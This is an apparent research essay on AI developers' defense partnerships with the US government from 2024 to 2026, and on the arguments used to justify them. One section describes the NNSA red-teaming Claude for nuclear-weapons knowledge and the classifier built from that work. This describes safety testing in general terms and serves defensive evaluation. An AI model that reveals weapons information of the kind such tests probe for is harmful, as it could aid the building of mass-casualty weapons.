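OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, announced on 4 December 2024, brought OpenAI closer to the use of force. Anduril makes drones and other weapons, and Lattice, a software platform that connects them. The two companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's systems to protect American and allied personnel from drones. Their announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), described the goal as helping these systems "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time".

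OpenAI's deal with Anduril differed from ordinary resale. Palantir offered agencies a general model for many kinds of analysis, but OpenAI would train its models specifically to counter drones, using Anduril's data on drone threats and operations. Anduril would then have a better product to sell to the armed forces. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the deal OpenAI's most significant push yet into defense.

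OpenAI's usage policy still banned developing or using weapons. The project's purely defensive purpose made it easier to reconcile with that rule, but a system that helps shoot down aircraft seems to be at least part of a weapon. Lucy Suchman had worried about this kind of case when OpenAI rewrote the rule eleven months earlier.

The announcement also framed the deal partly as international rivalry, starting with the reference to American AI leadership in its title. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) placed the deal in a global race, chiefly with China. The immediate purpose was narrower, as Anduril wanted software to help stop drones that were threatening troops.

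### Prototype agreements and their ceilings

In 2025, the Pentagon began signing agreements directly with developers. It used prototype other transaction agreements, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as legally binding but flexible ways to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations of a traditional contract.

Evidence already suggested that AI companies would like this kind of agreement. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them. He found that the industry generally considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Firms wanted quick awards, room to negotiate and freedom to change a product as they built it, while traditional contracts tended to fix the requirements in advance.

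His sample covered AI firms of all sizes, so the result may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. But it weakens the assumption that AI companies in general had to be persuaded to do defense work. Procurement may have been the obstacle for many of them.

OpenAI received the first of the large agreements on 16 June 2025 and launched "OpenAI for Government" at the same time. The initiative brought together its existing work with agencies including NASA, the Treasury and the Air Force. It also offered custom models for national security on a limited basis, as TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reports.

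The Pentagon and OpenAI emphasized different parts of the work. The official notice referred to prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI stressed how AI could transform the department's "administrative operations", in a statement quoted in The Washington Times' *OpenAI scores $200 million contract*. Its examples included analyzing data on purchases and programs and supporting cyber defense, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the administrative one was easier to present to employees and customers who disliked weapons work.

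Three more agreements followed on 14 July. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) listed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in its announcement, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office wanted "agentic" tools, which carry out a series of steps instead of only producing text or images.

- Anthropic would work with Pentagon teams to adapt its models using the department's data. It already had Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. Anthropic described the award as a new chapter in national-security work that had begun more than a year earlier.
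- Google could offer its own cloud, chips and air-gapped systems (computers with no connection to outside networks) authorized for secret and top secret work, as TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reports. Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector business, presented the agreement as an extension of a long-standing collaboration.
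- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced "Grok for Government" and made its products available for any federal agency to buy, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

Developers could still claim to set some of the terms. TechSpot reports that OpenAI said its contract required the Pentagon to follow the company's usage policies. But those policies already allowed most military work that did not involve weapons.

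### Two million dollars out of two hundred million

Headlines described each agreement as a $200 million contract. According to the War Department's official notice, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the government "obligated", or legally committed, $1,999,998 on signing for each of the three July agreements. The notice lists the third recipient as AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. The other announcements list xAI instead, so xAI presumably signed through AIQ Phase.

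OpenAI's agreement also began with about $2 million, bringing the four initial commitments to about $8 million, or 1% of their combined ceiling of $800 million. The companies would receive the full sum only if the Pentagon exercised all its options, and Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) warned that there was no guarantee it would.

Spending under OpenAI's award appears to have been slower than its original schedule suggested. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted the planned completion date of July 2026 with the Pentagon's other big technology contracts, some of which spread their headline sums over a decade. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal entry for OpenAI's agreement, shows total obligations of $2.0 million as of 31 March 2026. The Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded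 potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

The other entries are less informative about later spending. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* for Google, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase each list a value of up to $1,999,998. The Anthropic and AIQ Phase entries date from August 2025, a month after the awards, so they would not show anything the Pentagon added later.

Public records can also miss money paid through other channels. US Cyber Command signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows $3.5 million obligated on it, more than the record shows for the better-known $200 million agreement.

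Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, found only one contract with Anthropic, a State Department award of $18,960, on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site. The site evidently did not list the Pentagon agreement as a contract, and payments for Claude through Palantir or Amazon would probably appear under those companies' names. Classified purchases may not appear at all. The Pentagon's publicly recorded commitments to the developers were a tiny fraction of the advertised sums, and its total spending on their models is unknown. Even the full ceilings were small compared with the companies' civilian funding.

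### GenAI.mil

Prototype agreements gave new tools to selected teams, whereas GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched on 9 December 2025, was for everyone in the department. Its first model was Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud (2025) said could reach 3 million civilian and military personnel. Google ran the model on a commercial cloud with IL5 authorization, so staff could use it for unclassified but not classified work.

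The War Department (2025) announced Gemini as the first of several models. Arroyo (2025) reports in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested tasks such as writing documents and doing research. Much of this resembles how any large employer uses a chatbot, although Hegseth told staff that mastering the tool would help them outpace adversaries.

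OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined the platform later. Grant's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military* dates the Grok announcement to late December 2025, with integration planned for early 2026. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for unclassified, document-heavy work, including planning, policy and logistics. Chatham House also lists Claude among the platform's models, but Lopez's official account mentions only Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT.

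The Pentagon said in May 2026 that more than 1.3 million of 3 million potential users had used GenAI.mil in its first five months. The models had spread widely, but the figure doesn't measure how much people relied on them. "Used" could mean a single login, and Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in immediately.

How the Pentagon pays for the platform is also unclear. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* describes the platform as the result of Google's July 2025 agreement. HigherGov lists that agreement at less than $2 million, which seems very low for a service open to 3 million people. The entry may be out of date, the money may come from another contract, or Google may be charging little to gain users.

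A shared platform makes each developer easier to replace. An employee who dislikes Gemini's answer can try ChatGPT on the same site, and the department can drop one supplier without taking chatbots away from its staff.

### Eight companies for classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon extended this approach to secret systems by announcing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. It added Oracle a few hours later. Harris and Cho list xAI where the Pentagon lists SpaceX. Starshield AI supplies Grok on GenAI.mil. Reflection is a newer startup backed by Nvidia.

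Only some of the eight "frontier AI companies" train leading models. Others supply the chips or cloud services that models need to run. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 (IL6 and IL7).

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when each model would be available or how much, if anything, it would pay. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed in February to deploy on the classified network, right after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that the department was already using technology from OpenAI and SpaceX, and that news of Google's deal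 had come out earlier that week.

The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, allows "lawful operational use" and does not mention the companies' usage policies. Individual contracts may still contain limits, but the Pentagon publicly presented the law as the relevant boundary.

The department's announcement, which did not list Anthropic, also used the language of rivalry to describe what the department expected from suppliers. The department said that it and its partners shared a conviction that American leadership in AI was indispensable to national security. It added that this leadership depended on developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions. By this reasoning, a developer that restricts lawful military use weakens the country.

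Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, gave DefenseScoop a less dramatic reason for the agreements. She called the Pentagon "the world's largest bureaucracy" and expected the models to help with forms, briefing papers and talking points. She also thought that comparing several models would teach users the strengths and weaknesses of each. She thought the Pentagon would have to train people not to trust the models too much if it wanted to make a real difference.

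### Who moved first, and who asked

Anthropic seems to have been the first frontier AI developer with models on classified networks. Harris and Cho report that it claimed to be first in June 2024, and Kahn says it "paved the way" for the others. Microsoft was approved to offer OpenAI's models at the highest level, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim, because an approved service may have few users. DefenseScoop reports that, of the original GenAI.mil partners, only Anthropic had models that the department had also integrated into its classified work.

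Anthropic, a company very concerned with AI risk, moved first. This fits the catastrophic-risk explanation, which predicts that worried companies will approach security agencies early. But Anthropic also had a practical advantage, because Amazon already sold cloud services to intelligence agencies and their analysts already used Palantir's software. The order in which companies moved is therefore not enough to show whether Anthropic acted out of concern about risk or because it had easier access to these customers.

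OpenAI signed the first of the four large prototype agreements, and Google was first on GenAI.mil, probably in part because its cloud already had the necessary authorization. This supports the idea that companies whose products suit the military's needs sign first, though in this case being suitable meant having accredited computers as much as good models.

The rule changes came before the publicly announced deals. OpenAI deleted its military ban 11 months before the Anduril partnership and 17 months before its prototype agreement. Anthropic introduced its exceptions about five months before the Palantir announcement, and Google dropped its weapons pledge five months before its 2025 agreement. The companies have not published when negotiations began, so the rules may have changed after that point. OpenAI and Anthropic each already had a government customer, or the prospect of one, when they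 changed their rules.

The evidence is mixed on who approached whom first. In 2024, the developers seem to have been at least as eager as the government. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI was pitching to the military, and Bloomberg Law wrote in December that the company had been seeking more national-security partnerships. The Pentagon was moving carefully. It set up Task Force Lima after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the task force spent almost 18 months studying generative AI before endorsing further work on it. That work can't have finished before spring 2024, so OpenAI deleted its ban on military use while the Pentagon was still deciding what it wanted.

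In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company "really want[s] to engage in national security areas", according to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025). The federal entries classify the prototype agreements as competed awards under a program solicitation, meaning the Pentagon invited proposals and companies chose to respond.

In 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He said his department "went out" to find several suppliers and "got them to agree to sign up". He had an interest in making Anthropic look replaceable, so he may have exaggerated how much persuasion the other suppliers needed, but his account fits the sequence of deals. Government demand explains the agreements of 2025 and 2026 well, but the first moves of 2024 came more from developers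 looking for customers and contractors looking for better software.

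## The argument that democracies must lead in AI

By late 2024, developers looking for defense customers also had a public argument for serving them. The argument is that powerful AI will decide which countries dominate the world, so democracies must have it first and the companies that build it should help them. This is the most developed form of the rivalry framing. Like a warning about China, it gives a government a reason to want AI, but it also gives a company with scruples about weapons a reason to work with an army.

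In full, it has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Powerful AI will greatly shift the balance of military and economic power.
2. Somebody will build it, and latecomers may never catch up.
3. Democracies are safer holders of that power than autocracies.
4. Democracies should therefore lead in AI.
5. They can lead only if their armed forces and intelligence agencies use the best models, which private companies make.
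6. Developers should therefore supply those agencies.

Executives often stopped at the claim that democracies should lead, and left out the part about the military.

### From a newspaper article to an export offer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in The Washington Post on 25 July 2024 that democracies must lead in AI. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) reports that he described a choice between AI that the United States and its allies share with the world and AI that authoritarian governments use to "cement and expand their power". He wrote that there was "no third option". As evidence of the threat, he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's plan to lead the field by 2030.

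Altman wanted stronger security to protect the coalition's lead, far more data centers and power plants, a policy on AI exports and foreign investment, and new models for setting international norms. He did not include supplying the armed forces among these four steps. More data centers and power plants would have helped OpenAI whatever China did. He complained to Axios, in *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), that he didn't see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in government. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, noticed an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

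OpenAI applied the argument to defense agencies on 24 October 2024, the day of Biden's National Security Memorandum. OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies "should continue to take the lead in AI development" and that AI could help them protect people and deter adversaries. It gave mild examples, including the DARPA work, a foreign-aid agency's use of ChatGPT to reduce paperwork, and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It suggested logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm as future uses.

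OpenAI's product policy and national security teams would check each proposed use against the company's usage policies and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. The values are so broad that it is hard to tell which projects they would exclude. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced its drone-defense partnership with Anduril, which was much closer to combat than any of the October examples.

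Also in October 2024, Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what AI could do for the world. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace by itself, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. Amodei therefore proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organization RAND. It would work roughly as follows:

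1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, builds bigger systems quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
2. It uses the resulting lead to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to countries that support its strategy, which he called the carrot.
4. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated and eventually do better by giving up the contest and accepting the same offer.

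Amodei called this his "current guess" and expected it to require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. Unlike Altman in July, he gave military power an explicit role. Anthropic also had business reasons to build bigger systems quickly, so the strategy required little that the company wasn't already doing.

OpenAI used the argument to sell infrastructure. On 7 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) invited other governments to build on "democratic AI rails". It offered to help them build data centers, adapt ChatGPT for their citizens and start national funds for new companies. In return, they would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project. The company planned to start with ten such partnerships, in coordination with the US government. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) quoted Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, saying that the world would have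 to choose between democratic and autocratic AI.

In an accompanying document on security, OpenAI said it aimed to build a broad coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" while keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America. A month later, it addressed Europe in *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) and warned of China's progress with an "autocratic version of AI". None of this was defense work. Because the same argument can justify a data center abroad as easily as a Pentagon contract, it is not a very specific explanation of why a company chose the contract.

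### Would AI shift power, and would a lead last?

Amodei has defended the claim about power in the most detail. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million AI workers. Ten million each could work on military strategy, drone production, weapons research, and so on. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

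This comparison assumes that AI becomes that capable and that factories, materials and testing don't slow it down much. But the premise could hold in a weaker form, since a technology can change the balance of power without winning wars by itself. Amodei also pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, as proof that AI already matters strategically.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considered the objection that nuclear weapons might still protect a country that fell behind in AI. He answered that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He admitted that this might be impossible, but thought the stakes too high to rely on that.

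There is more evidence against a lasting lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Amodei, however, emphasized that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that AI that helps design its successor could let the leader pull away. Both can be right, because two countries' best models can score similarly on tests while one country can run far more copies. But Amodei's argument supports restricting chip exports more directly than it supports selling models to the military.

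Altman's "no third option" also left out the possibility that all sides slow down. The physicist Max Tegmark has described a camp within AI safety that considers superintelligence inevitable and concludes that its own side had better build it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he called the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", regardless of one's ethics. One problem is that if nobody can control the most powerful systems, a democracy that builds them first gains nothing it can use. This objection should most worry a company like Anthropic, which takes loss of control seriously. Amodei is skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he thinks governments might agree on restraints against biological weapons.

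There is some direct evidence for the claim that autocracies are more dangerous with AI. Etzioni, in *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?*, cites a study of China in which local unrest led governments to buy facial-recognition systems, which then suppressed later unrest. But democracies may be safer in general even if a particular democratic government is not. Current Affairs criticized Amodei for a "shockingly simplistic" division between good democracies and bad autocracies at a time when, in its view, the American military served an imperialist president. Amodei conceded that the safeguards against governments using security forces against their own people were eroding in some democracies.

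### From leading in AI to supplying an army

A democracy could lead in AI without any particular developer selling to its armed forces. It could restrict chip exports, protect models from theft, fund research and build power plants. Altman asked for similar measures in July 2024.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that democracies had to "match and outclass" autocratic threats militarily. He said Anthropic supplied American and allied defense and intelligence agencies because democracies needed help resisting autocracies. If military strength matters and now depends on AI, someone has to provide the AI.

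The argument that democracies must lead in AI still doesn't settle which company should supply the military. While Anthropic had few or no rivals on classified networks, its refusal might have left analysts without a comparable tool. Once the Pentagon had eight suppliers, a refusal by any one of them would have mattered much less. The duty to supply is therefore strongest for the first company and weakens as others join. Commercial pressure instead grows, because each competitor's contract makes it more uncomfortable to stay out. The rush of agreements in 2025 fits commercial pressure better than it fits a duty to supply.

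The strength of the argument also depends on how the AI is used. Software that helps defend a power grid from hackers has a plausible connection to the survival of democracy, while a chatbot that helps a Pentagon clerk write a memo may be useful but has little effect on the balance of world power.

### When the democratic government is the danger

Anyone who supports arming democracies with AI because they are accountable has to decide what happens when they abuse it. Amodei ranked the possible abusers of AI by how much they worried him in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 and covered that day in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second. AI tools need few operators, so a government might no longer depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse an unlawful order.

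Amodei would let democracies defend themselves with AI as long as this did not make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He considered domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He thought fully autonomous weapons were a harder case because they could help defend a country such as Ukraine, and he asked for great caution and safeguards.

He didn't think existing law was enough. He wrote that a government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the Constitution. In the past, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was disloyal. If he is right, a developer that permits every lawful use of its AI also permits this kind of surveillance.

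In its principles of July 2026, OpenAI left more to elected governments. It lists uses it will refuse, but it accepts that some protective uses involve force or intrusions on privacy. Where governments are accountable and act within the rule of law, it wrote, "those decisions belong to them". It also rejected the idea that "a small group of private actors" should decide how governments use AI. If a partner keeps acting against the principles, OpenAI may narrow or end the partnership.

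A company that overrules an elected government puts its own judgment above the accountability that supposedly made the government a safe customer. But if it always defers, it has no way to respond if the government becomes dangerous. Amodei acknowledged part of the problem when he listed AI companies among the possible abusers. Neither he nor OpenAI gave a clear test for when a government stops being democratic enough to arm.

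### Customers that are not democracies

"Democratic AI" can mean AI made in a democracy, AI that respects people's freedom, or AI that the public controls. *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, in The New Atlantis, discusses Altman's vision of "society as a whole" deciding what AI should do. In May 2025, OpenAI defined the term by examples, including people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, preventing governments from using AI "to amass control", and free competition. *Can AI be ‘democratic’?*, in The Christian Science Monitor (2025), found it still unclear what the phrase meant or how it would affect the technology's use.

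The meaning of "democratic AI" matters when a customer is an autocracy. Schwartz (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, spoke at a forum for Southeast Asian and Gulf economies three weeks after the company made its offer to other countries. The Gulf states are monarchies. If "democratic AI" means American AI, a sale there spreads it and keeps a Chinese competitor out. But the sale could also help a government use AI to amass control, which "democratic AI" is supposed to prevent under the other definition.

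OpenAI came closer to admitting this in 2026, when it wrote in its principles that some important American allies and partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". OpenAI says it may count strategic alignment in their favor but will also consider human rights, oversight and the risks of each project.

Amodei, too, leaves room for such countries. He warned in January 2026 that non-democratic governments could seize large data centers on their territory, which companies from democracies had often helped to build. He worried less about this than about China, because running a model doesn't give a country the ability to develop a better one. In June, he proposed that his coalition begin with democracies and gradually admit less naturally aligned countries that met its standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression. In practice, proponents of the argument have been firmer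 about excluding China than about excluding other autocracies.

### Which came first, the argument or the decision?

The argument that America should lead in AI predates the changes to the companies' rules on military use. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Altman connected democratic values in AI with American leadership. In July 2023, Amodei recommended to the same subcommittee that the United States secure the AI supply chain and keep its lead. Neither proposed selling models to the armed forces.

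OpenAI deleted its military ban eight months after Altman's testimony but six months before his full article appeared. It applied the argument to national-security work three months after the article. In October, OpenAI wrote that it had developed its framework for judging national-security partnerships "over the past several months", so the framework probably came after the deletion too.

Anthropic's steps followed a similar order but were closer together. It created exceptions for government agencies in mid-2024, Amodei published his coalition proposal in October, and the company announced its Palantir partnership in November. Meta opened Llama to defense agencies and made its argument for American leadership in the same post. Google also wrote about democracies leading in AI when it dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025.

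A count of the companies' statements over several years could show more precisely when their language changed, but no published study seems to have made one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's description of a "global AI competition". But it is a legal argument rather than a systematic count, and both quotations date from March 2025, too late to explain the rule changes.

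The dates are consistent with Altman and Amodei sincerely believing the argument. Both had spoken about American leadership before their companies loosened any military rules, and they may have explained what it implied only when governments began to ask about AI and security. Amodei's proposal is also more detailed than a mere justification would need to be, and by 2026 it included limits on what Anthropic's own customers should do.

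A less flattering reading is that the companies already wanted defense work and later settled on the argument about democracies as the best case for it. OpenAI already had a military project when it deleted the ban, and it didn't mention democracies when it had to explain the change. It published its fullest early statement of the argument on the day the White House invited more cooperation, then used much the same language to offer data centers to foreign governments.

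The second reading fits the record of OpenAI's January 2024 decision better, though the first may be partly true. A general belief in American leadership could have made executives comfortable with military work, while a particular project gave them a reason to change the rule that month. The dates are much weaker evidence for Anthropic, because the exceptions, the essay and the Palantir deal all came within about half a year. Turning away a profitable autocratic customer, or refusing to let a democratic government use AI in a way that would make it more repressive, would be better evidence of sincerity than any of these dates.

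### The argument in 2026

In 2024, Altman and Amodei wrote mainly about beating authoritarian rivals. By 2026, their companies were writing much more about restraining democratic governments. In January of that year, Amodei compared armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

His June essay went further in both directions. Amodei wanted coalition members to defend each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefenses and classified computing capacity. He also proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending the government's ability to buy Americans' data from private companies for mass analysis. He argued that autonomous weapons should have to respond to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an off switch controlled by judges.

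OpenAI's language changed similarly. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, it wrote that governments should deploy AI in ways that reinforce democratic accountability. In its principles, OpenAI adds that this accountability requires "democratic capacity", meaning that governments need access to powerful AI to understand and govern it. This would give OpenAI a reason to supply governments with AI even if China fell far behind.

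In August, OpenAI extended the reasoning to the bodies that supervise security agencies. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* argues that small teams with "paper-era methods" can hardly review systems that operate at machine speed. The concern is reasonable, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the solution, since it suggests in its principles that overseers use AI themselves.

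## How warnings of catastrophe brought developers to the security agencies

The argument about democracies begins with a foreign rival. Developers had another reason to approach the security agencies, which would have existed without any rival: they warned that their own models might help somebody build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. In theory, checking such a warning could end in defense sales:

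1. A developer warns that its models may be able to help people make weapons.
2. Checking this takes secret knowledge, because only someone who knows how a warhead works can tell whether a model's answer about warheads is right.
3. Government specialists have that knowledge, so the developer signs an agreement with their agency.
4. The tests need a secure computer system and probably some staff with security clearances.
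5. The developer now has a model that runs on a classified system, officials who know it, and employees who may work on secret projects. It can offer all of this to a paying customer.

Nobody in this sequence has to want defense work at the start.

### Reporting duties and voluntary tests

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies training the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order defined these models partly by whether they could make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction. It also directed the Energy Department to develop ways of testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

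The reporting duty itself did little to bring developers closer to the military. The reports went to a civilian department, and a company could write them without cleared staff or a classified network. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Biden had based the duty on the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic a year later for a very different purpose.

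In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their models for national-security risks before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). These agreements came too late to explain either company's first moves toward defense work. OpenAI had removed its ban on military use seven months before, and Anthropic had created its exceptions for government agencies earlier that summer.

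### Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge

Anthropic's work with the Energy Department is a much better example of warnings of catastrophe bringing a developer to a security agency. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its specialists "red-teamed" the model, meaning they tried to make it reveal dangerous information. Anthropic told Axios it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Marina Favaro, who led the company's national-security policy, said the federal government had "unique expertise" that some of these evaluations needed. Six months after the tests began, Biden's National Security Memorandum called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run classified tests of this kind.

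After about a year, the two sides began to build a safeguard from what they had learned. According to Anthropic, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish a conversation about making weapons from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share it with Anthropic's team. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

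Anthropic and the NNSA then had to test the classifier without exposing nuclear secrets or users' private conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. It caught 94.8% of the artificial weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which analyzes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

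Anthropic did not publish what the red-teaming found, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude ever had any dangerous information. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized OpenAI's policy change in 2024, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. According to the institute's summary of her view, the safeguard is "security theater" because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets can't reveal them. That view may underrate what a model could piece together from public sources, and testing this would again require people who know the secrets.

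### What carried over into sales

Anthropic's work on dangerous capabilities developed alongside its sales work. If the tests had led to sales, one would expect the work on dangerous capabilities to have come first.

| Date | Work on dangerous capabilities | Work toward government customers |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | Joins the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-led research group | Forms partnerships with cloud providers and seeks federal security authorization |
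| April 2024 | NNSA begins testing Claude | |
| June 2024 | | Begins supporting the military on classified networks, by its own account |
| August 2024 | Signs a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute | |
| November 2024 | Makes the NNSA tests public | Announces the Palantir partnership |
| July 2025 | | Announces wider use at a nuclear weapons laboratory and signs the Pentagon agreement |
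| August 2025 | Announces the nuclear classifier | Agrees to supply all three branches of government |

Anthropic dates its support for the military to June 2024, only two months after the NNSA began its tests. Getting a model onto a classified network takes a long time, so the company was very probably preparing to serve customers before the tests could have taught it much. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the safety consortium, the cloud partnerships and the security authorization together as early steps toward government work, but doesn't claim that any of them led to another.

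The NNSA tests and the military sales overlapped most clearly in the computer systems they relied on. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon to prepare Claude for government use, including the tests, and Amazon's cloud also hosted Claude for Palantir's military customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) traces Anthropic's head start partly to a partnership that the intelligence agencies formed with Amazon in 2013, long before the tests. Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and an anonymous source told the newspaper that this relationship made it easier for Anthropic to get into military systems. Amazon may therefore have made both the tests and the sales possible.

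The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects, after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had the clearance before the break of February 2026, so the vetting must have begun by about August 2024. Experience with the NNSA may have helped Anthropic get the clearance, but no public evidence connects the two.

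There is also no public sign that the people who worked on the nuclear tests moved into sales. AIChief, a trade site, reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy set up the team that brought Claude into national-security work. He joined Anthropic in 2025 after six years at Amazon, where he oversaw AI deployments for government clients. His background again suggests a link to the cloud business.

The best evidence for a link comes from the Energy Department. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory that the NNSA oversees, would offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff to support research on nuclear deterrence and other subjects. The NNSA had by then been testing Claude for over a year, so an agency that had examined the model for danger also oversaw one of its large users. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)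 describes the purpose of the NNSA partnership as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, which would make testing and adoption parts of one project. Anthropic's own account, however, mentions only the assessment of nuclear proliferation risks.

Anthropic also used its safety work as a selling point. When it announced the Pentagon agreement, it offered to help defense experts anticipate hostile uses of AI, "drawing on our advanced risk forecasting capabilities". It wrote that its safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national-security work. This pitch would have been hard to make if Anthropic had never warned about its models.

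Other developers didn't need this route to reach military users. Testing may help explain why Anthropic moved so early, but Anthropic's relationship with Amazon explains at least as much.

### Did risk talk weaken military safety standards?

Warnings of catastrophe could also have helped militarize AI without leading any particular company to a security agency. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of "existential" risk and of an arms race with China let developers replace established safety standards with weaker ones of their own.

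Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, later helped to found the formal study of technological risk. He argued that experts should estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, and that society should decide how much of that risk to accept in exchange for its benefits. He thought it was a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision too. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

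Once society has set a limit, engineers have a number to meet. One common scale has four levels, ranging from the strictest, which allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, to the loosest, which allows one failure in ten.

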